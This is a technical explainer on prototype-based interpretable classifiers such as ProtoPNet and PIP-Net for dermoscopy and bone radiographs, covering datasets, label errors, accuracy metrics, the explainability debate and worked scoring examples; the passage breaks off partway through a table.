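# Prototype and other case-based classifiers for dermoscopy and bone X-rays: explanations, safety and security

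## Why diagnostic image classifiers are asked to explain themselves

Case-based image classifiers are neural networks that diagnose by comparing a patient's image with earlier or learned examples, and that show the clinician those comparisons as the explanation. Researchers have built them for dermoscopy, which photographs a skin lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens to show structures below the surface, and for radiographs, which are flat X-ray images, of bones and joints. One widely studied design, the part-prototype network, learns reference patterns called prototypes, displays each as patches from training images, and scores a new image by how strongly its parts match them.

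An ordinary network outputs only a probability of melanoma or of a fracture. A doctor deciding whether to remove a mole needs an explanation because the probability alone does not show whether the network relied on the lesion or on something irrelevant beside it.

### What clinicians look for

A dermatologist looking at a mole mainly wants to rule out melanoma. The usual checklist is ABCDE: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter of 6 mm or more, and evolution, meaning recent change. The review *Advances in melanoma* reports that these criteria are roughly 65% accurate with the naked eye. A dermatoscope magnifies the skin about tenfold and illuminates it with polarised light, which makes the outermost layer translucent and reveals structures underneath. One of these is the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines that is fairly regular in most benign moles and often uneven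 in melanoma.

Dermatologists have turned such signs into scores. In the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, where D stands for dermoscopic structures rather than diameter, the examiner scores asymmetry by laying two perpendicular axes over the lesion and giving one point for each axis across which the halves differ. The survey *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that 96% of melanomas in the original study scored the full two points, but so did 24% of benign lesions, so asymmetry alone is not enough to diagnose melanoma. The review *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* describes the seven-point checklist, which gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular dots, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs of regression.

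A radiologist reading a bone X-ray usually has several views of the same joint and looks for breaks in the outline of the bone, worn or displaced joints, abnormal patches within the bone, and metal from earlier surgery. Location also matters. Surgeons sort ankle fractures into Weber types A, B and C by the height of the break in the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg. Experts do not always agree. *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) compared three radiologists with the majority vote of three others using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on wrists, but only between 0.30 and 0.41 on fingers.

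### From pixels to a score

Most networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer has many small filters, each of which is a grid of weights. Each filter slides across the image and produces a number at every position for how well the patch there matches the filter's pattern. Early layers respond to edges and colours, while later layers use the output of earlier ones to respond to larger and more complex patterns.

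The last of these layers outputs a coarse grid. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network, trained on skin and bone images, that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 cells with 768 numbers in each. The 768 numbers in one cell form a feature vector, which describes roughly that part of the image. The numbers at one position in the vector, taken across all the cells, form a feature map. The vectors lie in the latent space, where image parts that the network treats alike have vectors close together. Case-based classifiers compare vectors in this space rather than pixels.

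An ordinary classifier reduces the grid to a score in two steps. It averages each feature map $f_k$ to a single number $\bar{f}_k$, then adds these numbers up with learned weights:

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \bar{f}_k$$

A final function converts $s$ into a probability. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this for every view of a limb, averaged the probabilities, and counted the limb as abnormal if the average exceeded 0.5. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the scores fit the labels. Nobody specifies what the 768 numbers should mean, and the meaning of most of them is unknown.

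### The public images and their labels

The main public source of dermoscopy images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Research groups select different images from it, so two papers that use ISIC seldom use the same set. Nauta and colleagues used 22,287 images, of which 2,553 showed malignant lesions. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) combined three ISIC collections with dermoscopy images from Derm7pt, for a total of 26,342 images, 18% of them melanomas. Derm7pt has more than 2,000 images, and its labels cover the items of the seven-point checklist, so researchers can test whether a model has learned the signs that dermatologists use. PH2 is a smaller public dermoscopy collection.

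The standard dataset for bone X-rays is MURA, from Stanford Hospital. It contains 40,561 radiographs of fingers, hands, wrists, forearms, elbows, upper arms and shoulders, grouped into 14,863 studies, each of which is one examination with all its views. Radiologists marked each study normal or abnormal as they read it for clinical purposes between 2001 and 2012, and recorded no further detail for the dataset. The label "abnormal" therefore covers very different findings. Among 100 abnormal studies whose reports Rajpurkar and colleagues reviewed, 53 had fractures, 48 had implanted hardware, 35 had degenerative joint disease and 29 had other findings, with many studies in more than one group. Nauta and colleagues, like others who work with single images, gave every view the label of its study, so a view that doesn't show the fracture still counts as abnormal.

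In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked MURA's labels by relabelling 714 studies without seeing the originals. Judged against the new labels, the original labels were correct for 92% of studies with fractures and 85% of those with hardware, but only 60% of those with degenerative disease. Overall, they agreed with the new labels on 80% of abnormal studies and 75% of normal ones. One reader is a weak standard, especially since the public files have far lower resolution than the images the original radiologists used. Still, a gap of this size limits what a test on MURA can prove. As Oakden-Rayner pointed out, a model can learn the errors in the training labels and then score well on test labels with the same errors.

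### Two ways of being wrong

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model labels as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy. Accuracy, the share of all cases that it labels correctly, is misleading when disease is rare, as it is in screening. Oakden-Rayner (2022), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, puts the rate of detected breast cancer in screening mammography at 0.3 to 0.7%.

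In a group of 10,000 people of whom 50 are ill, a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% detects 45 of the ill and misses 5. It correctly clears 8,955 of the 9,950 healthy people and raises a false alarm for the other 995. Of the 1,040 people it flags, about 4% are ill. A program that labelled everyone healthy would detect none of the ill but have an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 90% for the classifier.

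Lowering the threshold for suspecting disease raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Melanoma Biomarkers and Their Potential Application for In Vivo Diagnostic Imaging Modalities* reports this trade-off for doctors using the ABCDE criteria. Suspecting melanoma when two criteria are present gives a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 65%, while requiring three gives 66% and 80%. Readers also need to check which class a paper counts as the disease. Nauta and colleagues list a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 67.0% on ISIC, but their "sensitivity" refers to benign lesions, so the model caught only 67.0% of the malignant ones.

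### Heatmaps and models built to be readable

A post-hoc explanation is one that a second procedure computes for a finished model that was not built to explain itself. Such methods dominate clinical AI at present, according to the 2026 review *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, and for images they mostly produce heatmaps. The class activation map that Rajpurkar and colleagues used is among the simplest. It takes the weights from the formula above and applies them to the feature maps before averaging:

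$$M = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

The result is a grid of numbers, which software enlarges and overlays on the radiograph in colour. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other final layers. It weights each feature map by how much the class score would rise as the map's values increase, adds the weighted maps together, and keeps only the positive values. LIME works from outside the network by greying out patches of the image, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to those changes.

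Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues asked two dermatologists to grade asymmetry, border and colour in 100 melanomas, and then to grade heatmaps of the same lesions in a comparable way. Full or partial agreement ranged from 84.6% to 93.6% across five methods, with Grad-CAM highest. However, the design favoured agreement, because the network had classified all 100 lesions correctly and an earlier step had cut away most of the surrounding skin, which left the heatmaps little else to highlight. Heatmaps did worse on chest X-rays, where they consistently located disease less well than radiologists did in a comparison described in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

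The alternative is to constrain the model itself so that people can follow its computation. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 200 papers on this approach, which includes prototype models.

### Rudin's argument, and the objection

The best-known case for built-in explanation is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). She argues that a separate explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must differ from it in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always gives the same outputs as the model may rely on different features. For example, a model might predict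 rearrest from age and criminal record, while its "explanation" refers to race because race correlates with both, even though the model never used it.

This argument applies fully to LIME, which fits a second model. It applies less well to the class activation map, because for a network with the simple final layer above, the average of $M$ over the grid is exactly the score without the constant $b$. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them, and this objection seems the stronger of the two for medical images. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose heatmaps for "husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

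Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they are in general more accurate. When many models fit the same data about equally well, Rudin argues, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, and the larger gains came when people understood the results and fixed the data. Rudin therefore suggested a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

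The evidence for this is good for tables of meaningful variables. There was much less evidence for images, and it came largely from ProtoPNet, a prototype network that Rudin had helped develop. ProtoPNet came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on photographs, such as those of birds. The question is still open, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) treats a trade-off between performance and transparency as fundamental.

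Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc methods but draw a different conclusion. Current techniques fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients, so Ghassemi and colleagues recommend "rigorous internal and external validation", meaning tests on held-out data from the same source and on data from elsewhere, and advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Medicine has precedents for this. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises the ethicist Alex John London's observation that doctors often prescribe treatments on evidence that they work, even though nobody understands how.

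Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a developer can both validate and explain a model, and that an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They concede that the objection has force for images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to some accidental pattern in the same place. A prototype model reduces this uncertainty by adding a second picture that the region is supposed to resemble, but the doctor must still guess in what way the two are alike.

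When validation and explanation compete for time and money, validation should take priority, because only validation measures how often a classifier is wrong. Oakden-Rayner's thesis describes the computer-aided detection software that American mammography clinics adopted in the 1990s and 2000s, which did well in preclinical studies, brought no clinical benefit and may have done harm. But validation depends on accurate labels, and explanations can help find wrong ones. When one of their prototypes matched metal in a hand X-ray from MURA, Nauta and colleagues found that the image was labelled "normal". Reader studies are needed to determine whether such explanations help doctors diagnose better.

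### Why compare with cases

Doctors already teach and argue by example. Students learn what melanoma looks like from atlases, and doctors discuss difficult cases in conferences by recalling similar ones. Rudin observed that experts in general justify a visual judgement by pointing to parts of the image and saying why those parts mattered. An explanation such as "this area resembles that area in a confirmed melanoma" takes a form that clinicians know and can dispute.

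Part-prototype networks are also practical to train because they need only one label per image, which is all that MURA provides. A network could learn to point at fractures if physicians outlined every fracture in the training images, but Nauta and colleagues call such annotation complex, time-consuming and often unfeasible. The first stage of training in PIP-Net, the model they used, needs no labels at all. However, training with a label such as "normal" does not ensure that the network relies on bone. One pattern that PIP-Net learned to associate with normal studies in MURA was a piece of rotated text.

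## How ProtoPNet compares image parts with learned examples

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) grew out of an earlier design from the same group at Duke University. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classified handwritten digits by measuring each digit's distance, in latent space, from 15 learned prototypes. Each prototype represented a whole image. Because the prototypes were vectors, the network needed a decoder to turn them back into pictures. One term in the training objective pulled every prototype towards at least one training image, and another pulled every training image towards at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues removed the first term in a test on computer-generated cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. On digits, the full network was 99.22% accurate, compared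 with 99.23% for a similar network without prototypes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) dropped the decoder in *This Looks Like That* because, although digits are easy to redraw, it failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural images. In their network, ProtoPNet, each prototype represents part of an image. Its vector is an exact copy of the vector of a real patch in a training image, so that patch serves as the prototype's picture. They tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models, and researchers later applied it to medical images.

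### One image through the network

The convolutional layers turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length as $z$, the vector of one cell or patch, so the network can subtract one from the other, square the differences and add them up. The result is the squared distance $d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$. The network then converts the distance into a similarity:

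$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. For a distant patch, the fraction is close to 1 and the similarity is close to 0. For a perfect match, the similarity is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 9.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The similarity rises fastest near a perfect match, so a few close matches can outweigh many weak ones. Reducing $d^2$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the similarity by 0.65, while reducing it from 4.00 to 3.95 raises it by less than 0.01.

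Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per cell. Enlarged and laid over the image, they form a heatmap of where the prototype matches. For the classification itself, the network keeps only the highest of the 49, a step called max pooling:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\, \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Other versions of ProtoPNet pool similarities differently. The model in *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision* (Correia, Bissoto and colleagues, 2024) averages the few highest similarities to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles).

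Every prototype belongs to one class. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum over all prototypes, including those of other classes:

$$S_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$$

The weight starts at 1 if prototype $j$ belongs to class $k$ and at −0.5 if it does not, so resemblance to a nevus prototype lowers the melanoma score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### A worked example

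Suppose a small network has two melanoma prototypes and two nevus prototypes, and their best-matching patches in a new image lie at the squared distances below. We can ignore $\varepsilon$ because it is small.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Points for melanoma | Points for nevus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Melanoma 2 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
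| Nevus 1 | 4 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Nevus 2 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| **Class score** | | | **2.6** | **−0.6** |

The softmax converts these scores into a probability of about 96% for melanoma. The clinician sees this calculation illustrated in rows, each showing a patch of the new image, the prototype it matched, their similarity and the points.

Melanoma 2 and Nevus 2 match equally well and cancel each other out, so the diagnosis depends on the first row. If the squared distance to Melanoma 1 were 4 instead of 0.1, the two classes would tie. A dermatologist who thinks the patch looks nothing like Melanoma 1 therefore has a specific reason to doubt the result. The prototype names in the table give only the class. ProtoPNet doesn't label prototypes with terms such as "atypical pigment network", so the reader has to work out what the two patches have in common.

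### Training the patches and prototypes together

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes change together, while the weights of the last layer stay at 1 and −0.5. The objective is

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the influence of the other two terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost:

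$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of that class. For an image labeled "melanoma", the cluster cost is the distance between the closest pair of image patch and melanoma prototype, and training reduces it. The separation cost uses the closest pair of patch and nevus prototype, but has a minus sign, so training increases that distance. Over many images, typical melanoma patches move closer to melanoma prototypes and away from nevus prototypes.

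The cluster cost requires only one patch per image to match a prototype, so a label for the whole image is enough. Most of a melanoma photograph may be ordinary skin, and those patches need not match any prototype. But the objective does not specify which patch should match, so a prototype can also represent background. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes usually showed background, and they could remove these prototypes automatically. That check misses background features that occur mainly in one class.

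### Projection onto a real case

In the second stage, the network replaces each prototype of class $k$ with the nearest patch vector from any training image of that class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_k} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

where $Z_k$ contains all patches of all training images with the label $k$. Before this step, a prototype is a point that training has moved to wherever it reduces the objective, and there may be no image with a patch at that point. A picture of the nearest patch would then be only an approximate illustration, and the doctor could not tell how rough it was. After projection the two vectors are identical. The distance that the network computes for a new patient is then exactly the distance to that patch in an earlier patient's image, so it can show the earlier case as the thing it compared with.

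To draw a picture of a prototype, software computes the prototype's similarity map for the training image that supplied its patch, enlarges the map to the size of the image, and crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the map's values.

Moving the prototypes changes the scores, and Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only slightly and the weights between classes are 0, the score of the correct class falls by at most

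$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. A correct prediction survives if the top two scores differ by at least $2\Delta$. This is a demanding condition, because the product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2. With ten prototypes per class, the scores must differ by about 14 or more. With two per class, as in the worked example, they must differ by at least 2.8, but with weights of 1 and 0 the difference there is only 2.2. The theorem thus covers only clear-cut predictions. For the rest, developers have to measure accuracy before and after projection.

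### Fitting the last layer

The third stage leaves the patches and prototypes alone and adjusts only the weights, by minimising

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda \sum_k \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} \lvert w_{kj} \rvert$$

The second term penalises any weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, which pushes the initial −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce classification by elimination, such as assigning a bird to one species because it does not look like another. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so the optimisation cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. In the worked example, setting the weights between classes to 0 would give scores of 3.1 and 0.9 and lower the probability of melanoma from 96% to about 90%.

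ProtoPNet's original penalty discourages negative final weights but does not rule them out, although *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, describes the weights as restricted to positive values. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained ProtoPNet with 400 prototypes to separate benign from malignant mammograms. On average, 314 prototypes contributed positively and 84 negatively per image. A full explanation of one mammogram would therefore list almost 400 prototypes, but the figures in such papers usually show only the top few.

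On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was 76.1 to 80.2% accurate, depending on the convolutional layers, while ordinary networks with the same layers reached 74.6 to 82.3%. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and with two older sets of layers it was more accurate. Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy to 84.8% by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, which also triples the number of comparisons behind each answer.

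### Too many prototypes, and too many alike

Developers choose the number of prototypes per class before training. Chen and colleagues used ten for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total. A two-class diagnosis needs far fewer, but developers still have to guess how many. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to find the best number. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one can cover more of the patterns that matter.

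The losses also do little to prevent duplicates. The cluster cost is low when each image lies near one prototype of its class, and the separation cost concerns only prototypes of other classes, so two melanoma prototypes can end up in the same place. Pathak and colleagues found that only 36% of ProtoPNet's prototypes on mammograms matched an annotated abnormality, and that these covered about one distinct type of abnormality for every eight prototypes. Several of the other prototypes showed the same chest muscle. A variant called BRAIxProtoPNet++, which takes every prototype from a different training image, had about one distinct type for every three. PIP-Net, which can drop prototypes during training, did better still on this measure. ProtoPNet's losses allow duplicates in skin and bone images too, though these images differ from mammograms.

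ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the prototypes of different classes apart even when they show the same thing, such as the eyes of two similar sparrows. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains an ordinary ProtoPNet first and then merges prototypes that respond alike across the training images, even if their vectors are far apart. The classes share the merged prototype but keep their own weights for it. With one set of convolutional layers, merging reduced 2,000 bird prototypes to 400 and gave an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet that had 400 from the start. Chen and colleagues had reported 79.2% with the same type of layers and all 2,000 prototypes, so shortening the explanation this way probably lowers accuracy somewhat.

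ProtoPool learns a common pool of prototypes and their assignment to classes at the same time, without first training a full-sized network. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) reports that each prototype served 2.73 classes on average. But sharing may make the explanation harder to follow. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, cite a user study in which ProtoPool's shared prototypes were significantly less interpretable than those of ProtoPNet. Sharing also helps little when there are only two classes, because a prototype with equal weight for melanoma and nevus raises both scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

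ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype and sends the image down both branches, with more weight on the right branch the more strongly the prototype is present. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, set the right branch's weight at $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch, and the left branch gets the rest. The right branch gets 73% of the weight at a squared distance of 0.1 and 14% at a squared distance of 4. The weights multiply along each path, and the prediction is the average of the class probabilities at the ends of the paths, weighted by those products. After training, the tree can send each image down a single path without losing accuracy. For the 200 bird species, it needed about 200 prototypes, averaged eight decisions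 per path, and was more accurate than ProtoPNet.

A person can print such a tree and follow it by hand, which is impractical with 2,000 weighted scores. But in the tree, the absence of a prototype also counts as evidence, a kind of reasoning Chen and colleagues had tried to reduce. This is less of a drawback in medicine, since doctors also reason from missing signs. The greater risk is that when an image follows a single path, an early mistake sends it into the wrong half of the tree, and later matches cannot correct the mistake.

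### Findings that do not fit one patch

Each prototype in Chen and colleagues' networks covers one cell of the grid. In an image 224 pixels wide, a cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, although its vector also reflects some of the surrounding area. An irregular dot in a mole may be much smaller than this square, and a pigment network much larger.

Elhadri and colleagues describe several variants that relax the fixed shape of prototypes. Deformable ProtoPNet calculates shifts that adjust a prototype's position to the image, so a change of pose is less likely to prevent a match. ProtoViT uses a transformer, a type of network that splits an image into tiles and relates each tile to the others. It divides a prototype into sub-prototypes that can adapt to the image, and discards irrelevant ones. XProtoNet, designed for chest X-rays, learns a map of where each finding occurs, so a prototype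 can cover an area of any size.

Even with a flexible outline, max pooling gives the same score whether a pattern occurs once or twenty times, and the score does not record where the match was. Elhadri and colleagues list counting and relations between prototypes among the things these models cannot represent. Two signs that doctors use, the asymmetry of a mole and the height of an ankle fracture, are relations of this kind. A prototype can capture such a sign only if the vector of a single patch happens to contain enough information about the area around that patch.

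### Fewer labels and simpler training

ProtoPNet learns its prototypes for one set of labels and has to learn them again for a new task. ProtoSSL, by Song and colleagues, first learns a bank of prototypes from unlabelled recordings. It trains the network to give two recordings from the same patient similar patterns of prototype scores, while a second term keeps the prototypes apart, which directly addresses the problem of duplicates. For a new task, an algorithm assigns a fixed number of prototypes to each label, and projection ties them to real examples. When labelled electrocardiograms were scarce, with as few as 256 examples, ProtoSSL outperformed prototype networks trained with labels from the start. Song and colleagues also tested it on sound, but not on images. The method could help hospitals because they have many more images than reliable labels for them.

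Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, aim instead to replace the three stages with one. OPAL fixes the prototypes before training, as axes at right angles to each other, and gives each class $m$ of them. At every position in the image the prototypes compete for a total of 1, so a single patch cannot strongly support two at once. The network keeps the highest value for each prototype, scales the list to length 1 to obtain a vector $z$, and scores class $c$ by the distance to a fixed anchor $a_c$:

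$$S_c = -\lVert z - a_c \rVert, \qquad a_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{c,j}$$

Training uses only a cross-entropy loss. On photographs of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers. The anchor gives equal weight to all $m$ prototypes of a class, so an image scores best when all of them appear equally strongly. That suits birds, which all have a head and wings, but it may suit melanomas less well, since they can show one alarming sign and lack the others.

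OPAL also has no projection step. Its explanation marks the regions of the new image that produced the score, but its prototypes are axes rather than patches of earlier images. A developer could find and display the training images that most strongly activate an axis. Chen and colleagues had already objected to that approach in other networks because examples found afterwards are not used in the calculation.

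## How PIP-Net adds up evidence on a scoring sheet

PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) also scores an image by its parts, but each of its prototypes is one of the feature maps that the convolutional layers produce, so it stores no prototype vectors and measures no distances. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) aims to correct a weakness in how earlier networks group image parts. ProtoPNet trains patches from images of one class to lie near the same prototypes, whether or not the patches look alike. Nauta and colleagues illustrate the risk with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network trained to recognise the happy scenes could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog. A bone X-ray model could likewise merge fractures and metal implants, since both count as "abnormal" in MURA.

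### From image to class scores

PIP-Net starts from the usual grid of $H$ by $W$ cells with $D$ numbers in each. $D$ is 768 for ConvNeXt-tiny, the set of layers in the skin and bone models of Nauta and colleagues, and 2,048 for the older ResNet50. In every cell, PIP-Net applies a softmax to the raw numbers $a$:

$$z_{h,w,d} = \frac{e^{a_{h,w,d}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e^{a_{h,w,j}}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so $z_{h,w,d}$ works like the probability that the cell's patch shows prototype $d$. Ideally, one prototype gets nearly all of the total. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) uses the fixed total to limit how large a value an explanation can leave out. If the explanation lists a prototype with a value of 0.9 in a cell, no unlisted prototype can have more than 0.1 there.

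PIP-Net then keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image, its presence score:

$$p_d = \max_{h,w} z_{h,w,d}$$

Several prototypes can have presence scores near 1 in the same image, because their best matches may lie in different cells. As in ProtoPNet, taking the maximum discards the number of matches. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net may therefore be unsuitable when classes differ only in how many times a prototype occurs.

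The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum:

$$o_k = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\, w_{dk}, \qquad w_{dk} \geq 0$$

The weight $w_{dk}$ is the number of points that class $k$ receives if prototype $d$ is fully present. No weight is negative, and most are zero. *PIPNet3D* (2024) applies the same rule to brain scans, taking the maximum over a three-dimensional grid.

### Learning prototypes without labels

The first stage of training uses images but no diagnoses. According to Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, the software first shears, rotates or shifts an image to add variety. It then makes two copies and alters the brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast of each at random. It also crops the copies slightly, but a given cell still covers roughly the same part of the picture in both. The alignment loss compares the two copies, $z'$ and $z''$, cell by cell:

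$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \log\left(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

The dot product multiplies the two values of each prototype and adds up the products. If both copies have a value of 0.9 for one prototype and 0.1 for another, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss for that cell is 0.20. If both split the total evenly between the two prototypes, the loss is 0.69, even though their values are identical. The loss reaches 0 only when both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, so it favours assignments that are clear-cut as well as stable. Without this loss, a change of brightness could move a patch to a different prototype, and a patch could stay spread over many prototypes.

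On its own, however, the alignment loss has a useless solution, in which one prototype takes every patch of every image. The copies then always agree, the loss is 0, and the network has learned nothing. The uniformity loss, which Nauta and colleagues call the tanh-loss, prevents this by requiring every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of $B$ training images:

$$L_T = -\frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log\left(\tanh\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_{b,d}\right) + \varepsilon\right)$$

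The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. A prototype that is absent from the whole batch therefore adds a large penalty, limited only by the small constant $\varepsilon$. Before the division by $D$, a prototype that is fully present in one image adds 0.27, and one that is fully present in three adds 0.005. The loss doesn't penalize patterns for being common, which matters for plain skin or the dark background of an X-ray. On its own, the uniformity loss would ensure that every prototype appears, but not that it shows the same thing each time. Nauta and colleagues also increase the weight of the alignment loss gradually, because the useless solution is a particular danger early in training.

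The method depends on alterations that leave the meaning of a patch unchanged. Nauta and colleagues wanted copies that a person would still consider similar, which is reasonable for birds and cars. In dermoscopy, though, colour is a diagnostic sign, as with the blue-whitish veil. Training a network to ignore changes of hue could make it treat patches as the same when a dermatologist would distinguish them. The skin models used the same kinds of alterations, and the medical study did not test this effect separately.

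Since the first stage uses no labels, it learns whatever recurs in the images. In the hospital X-rays and MURA, Nauta and colleagues found prototypes for markers, tags and background that later received no weight for any class.

### Learning the scoring sheet

The second stage introduces the diagnoses. For three epochs, or passes through the training images, only the weights $w_{dk}$ change. The prototypes then change along with them, under the objective

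$$\lambda_C L_C + \lambda_A L_A + \lambda_T L_T$$

where $L_C$ is the cross-entropy and the constants are 2, 5 and 2. All weights start near 1. The software sets any weight that falls below 0.001 to zero, which also rules out negative weights.

ProtoPNet has an explicit penalty for unwanted weights, while PIP-Net removes them through the way the class scores enter $L_C$. During training, the network replaces each score $o_k$ with $\log(o_k^2 + 1)$ before applying the softmax. The exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm, so the probability of class $k$ becomes

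$$\frac{o_k^2 + 1}{\sum_j (o_j^2 + 1)}$$

Nauta and colleagues give the example of three classes with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax would assign the second class 98.3%, and training would gain almost nothing by lowering the other two scores. With the formula above, the second class gets only 84.6%, and reducing the other scores to zero would raise it to 95.6%. Training therefore has a reason to keep removing points that irrelevant prototypes give to the wrong classes. (In the supplement's algorithm, training also adjusts the exponent, so these figures hold only while it equals 2.)

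The logarithm also keeps a score of zero at zero, whereas common normalisation methods would change it. After training, the network outputs the plain sums, without the logarithm or the softmax.

On birds, more than 99% of the weights ended at zero. The medical models were somewhat less sparse, with 92.3% of weights at zero for ISIC, which left 119 prototypes, and 95.1% for MURA, which left 75. With 768 prototypes and two classes, the skin model has 1,536 weights, of which 7.7%, or about 118, are not zero, so nearly every remaining skin prototype gives points to only one class. Counting presence scores above 0.1, the network found an average of 13.8 of these prototypes in a skin image and 7.6 in a bone image.

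### Reading a sheet

Suppose a small skin model has three prototypes and produces the following sheet for a new lesion.

| Prototype | Presence score | Weight for malignant | Weight for benign | Points for malignant | Points for benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
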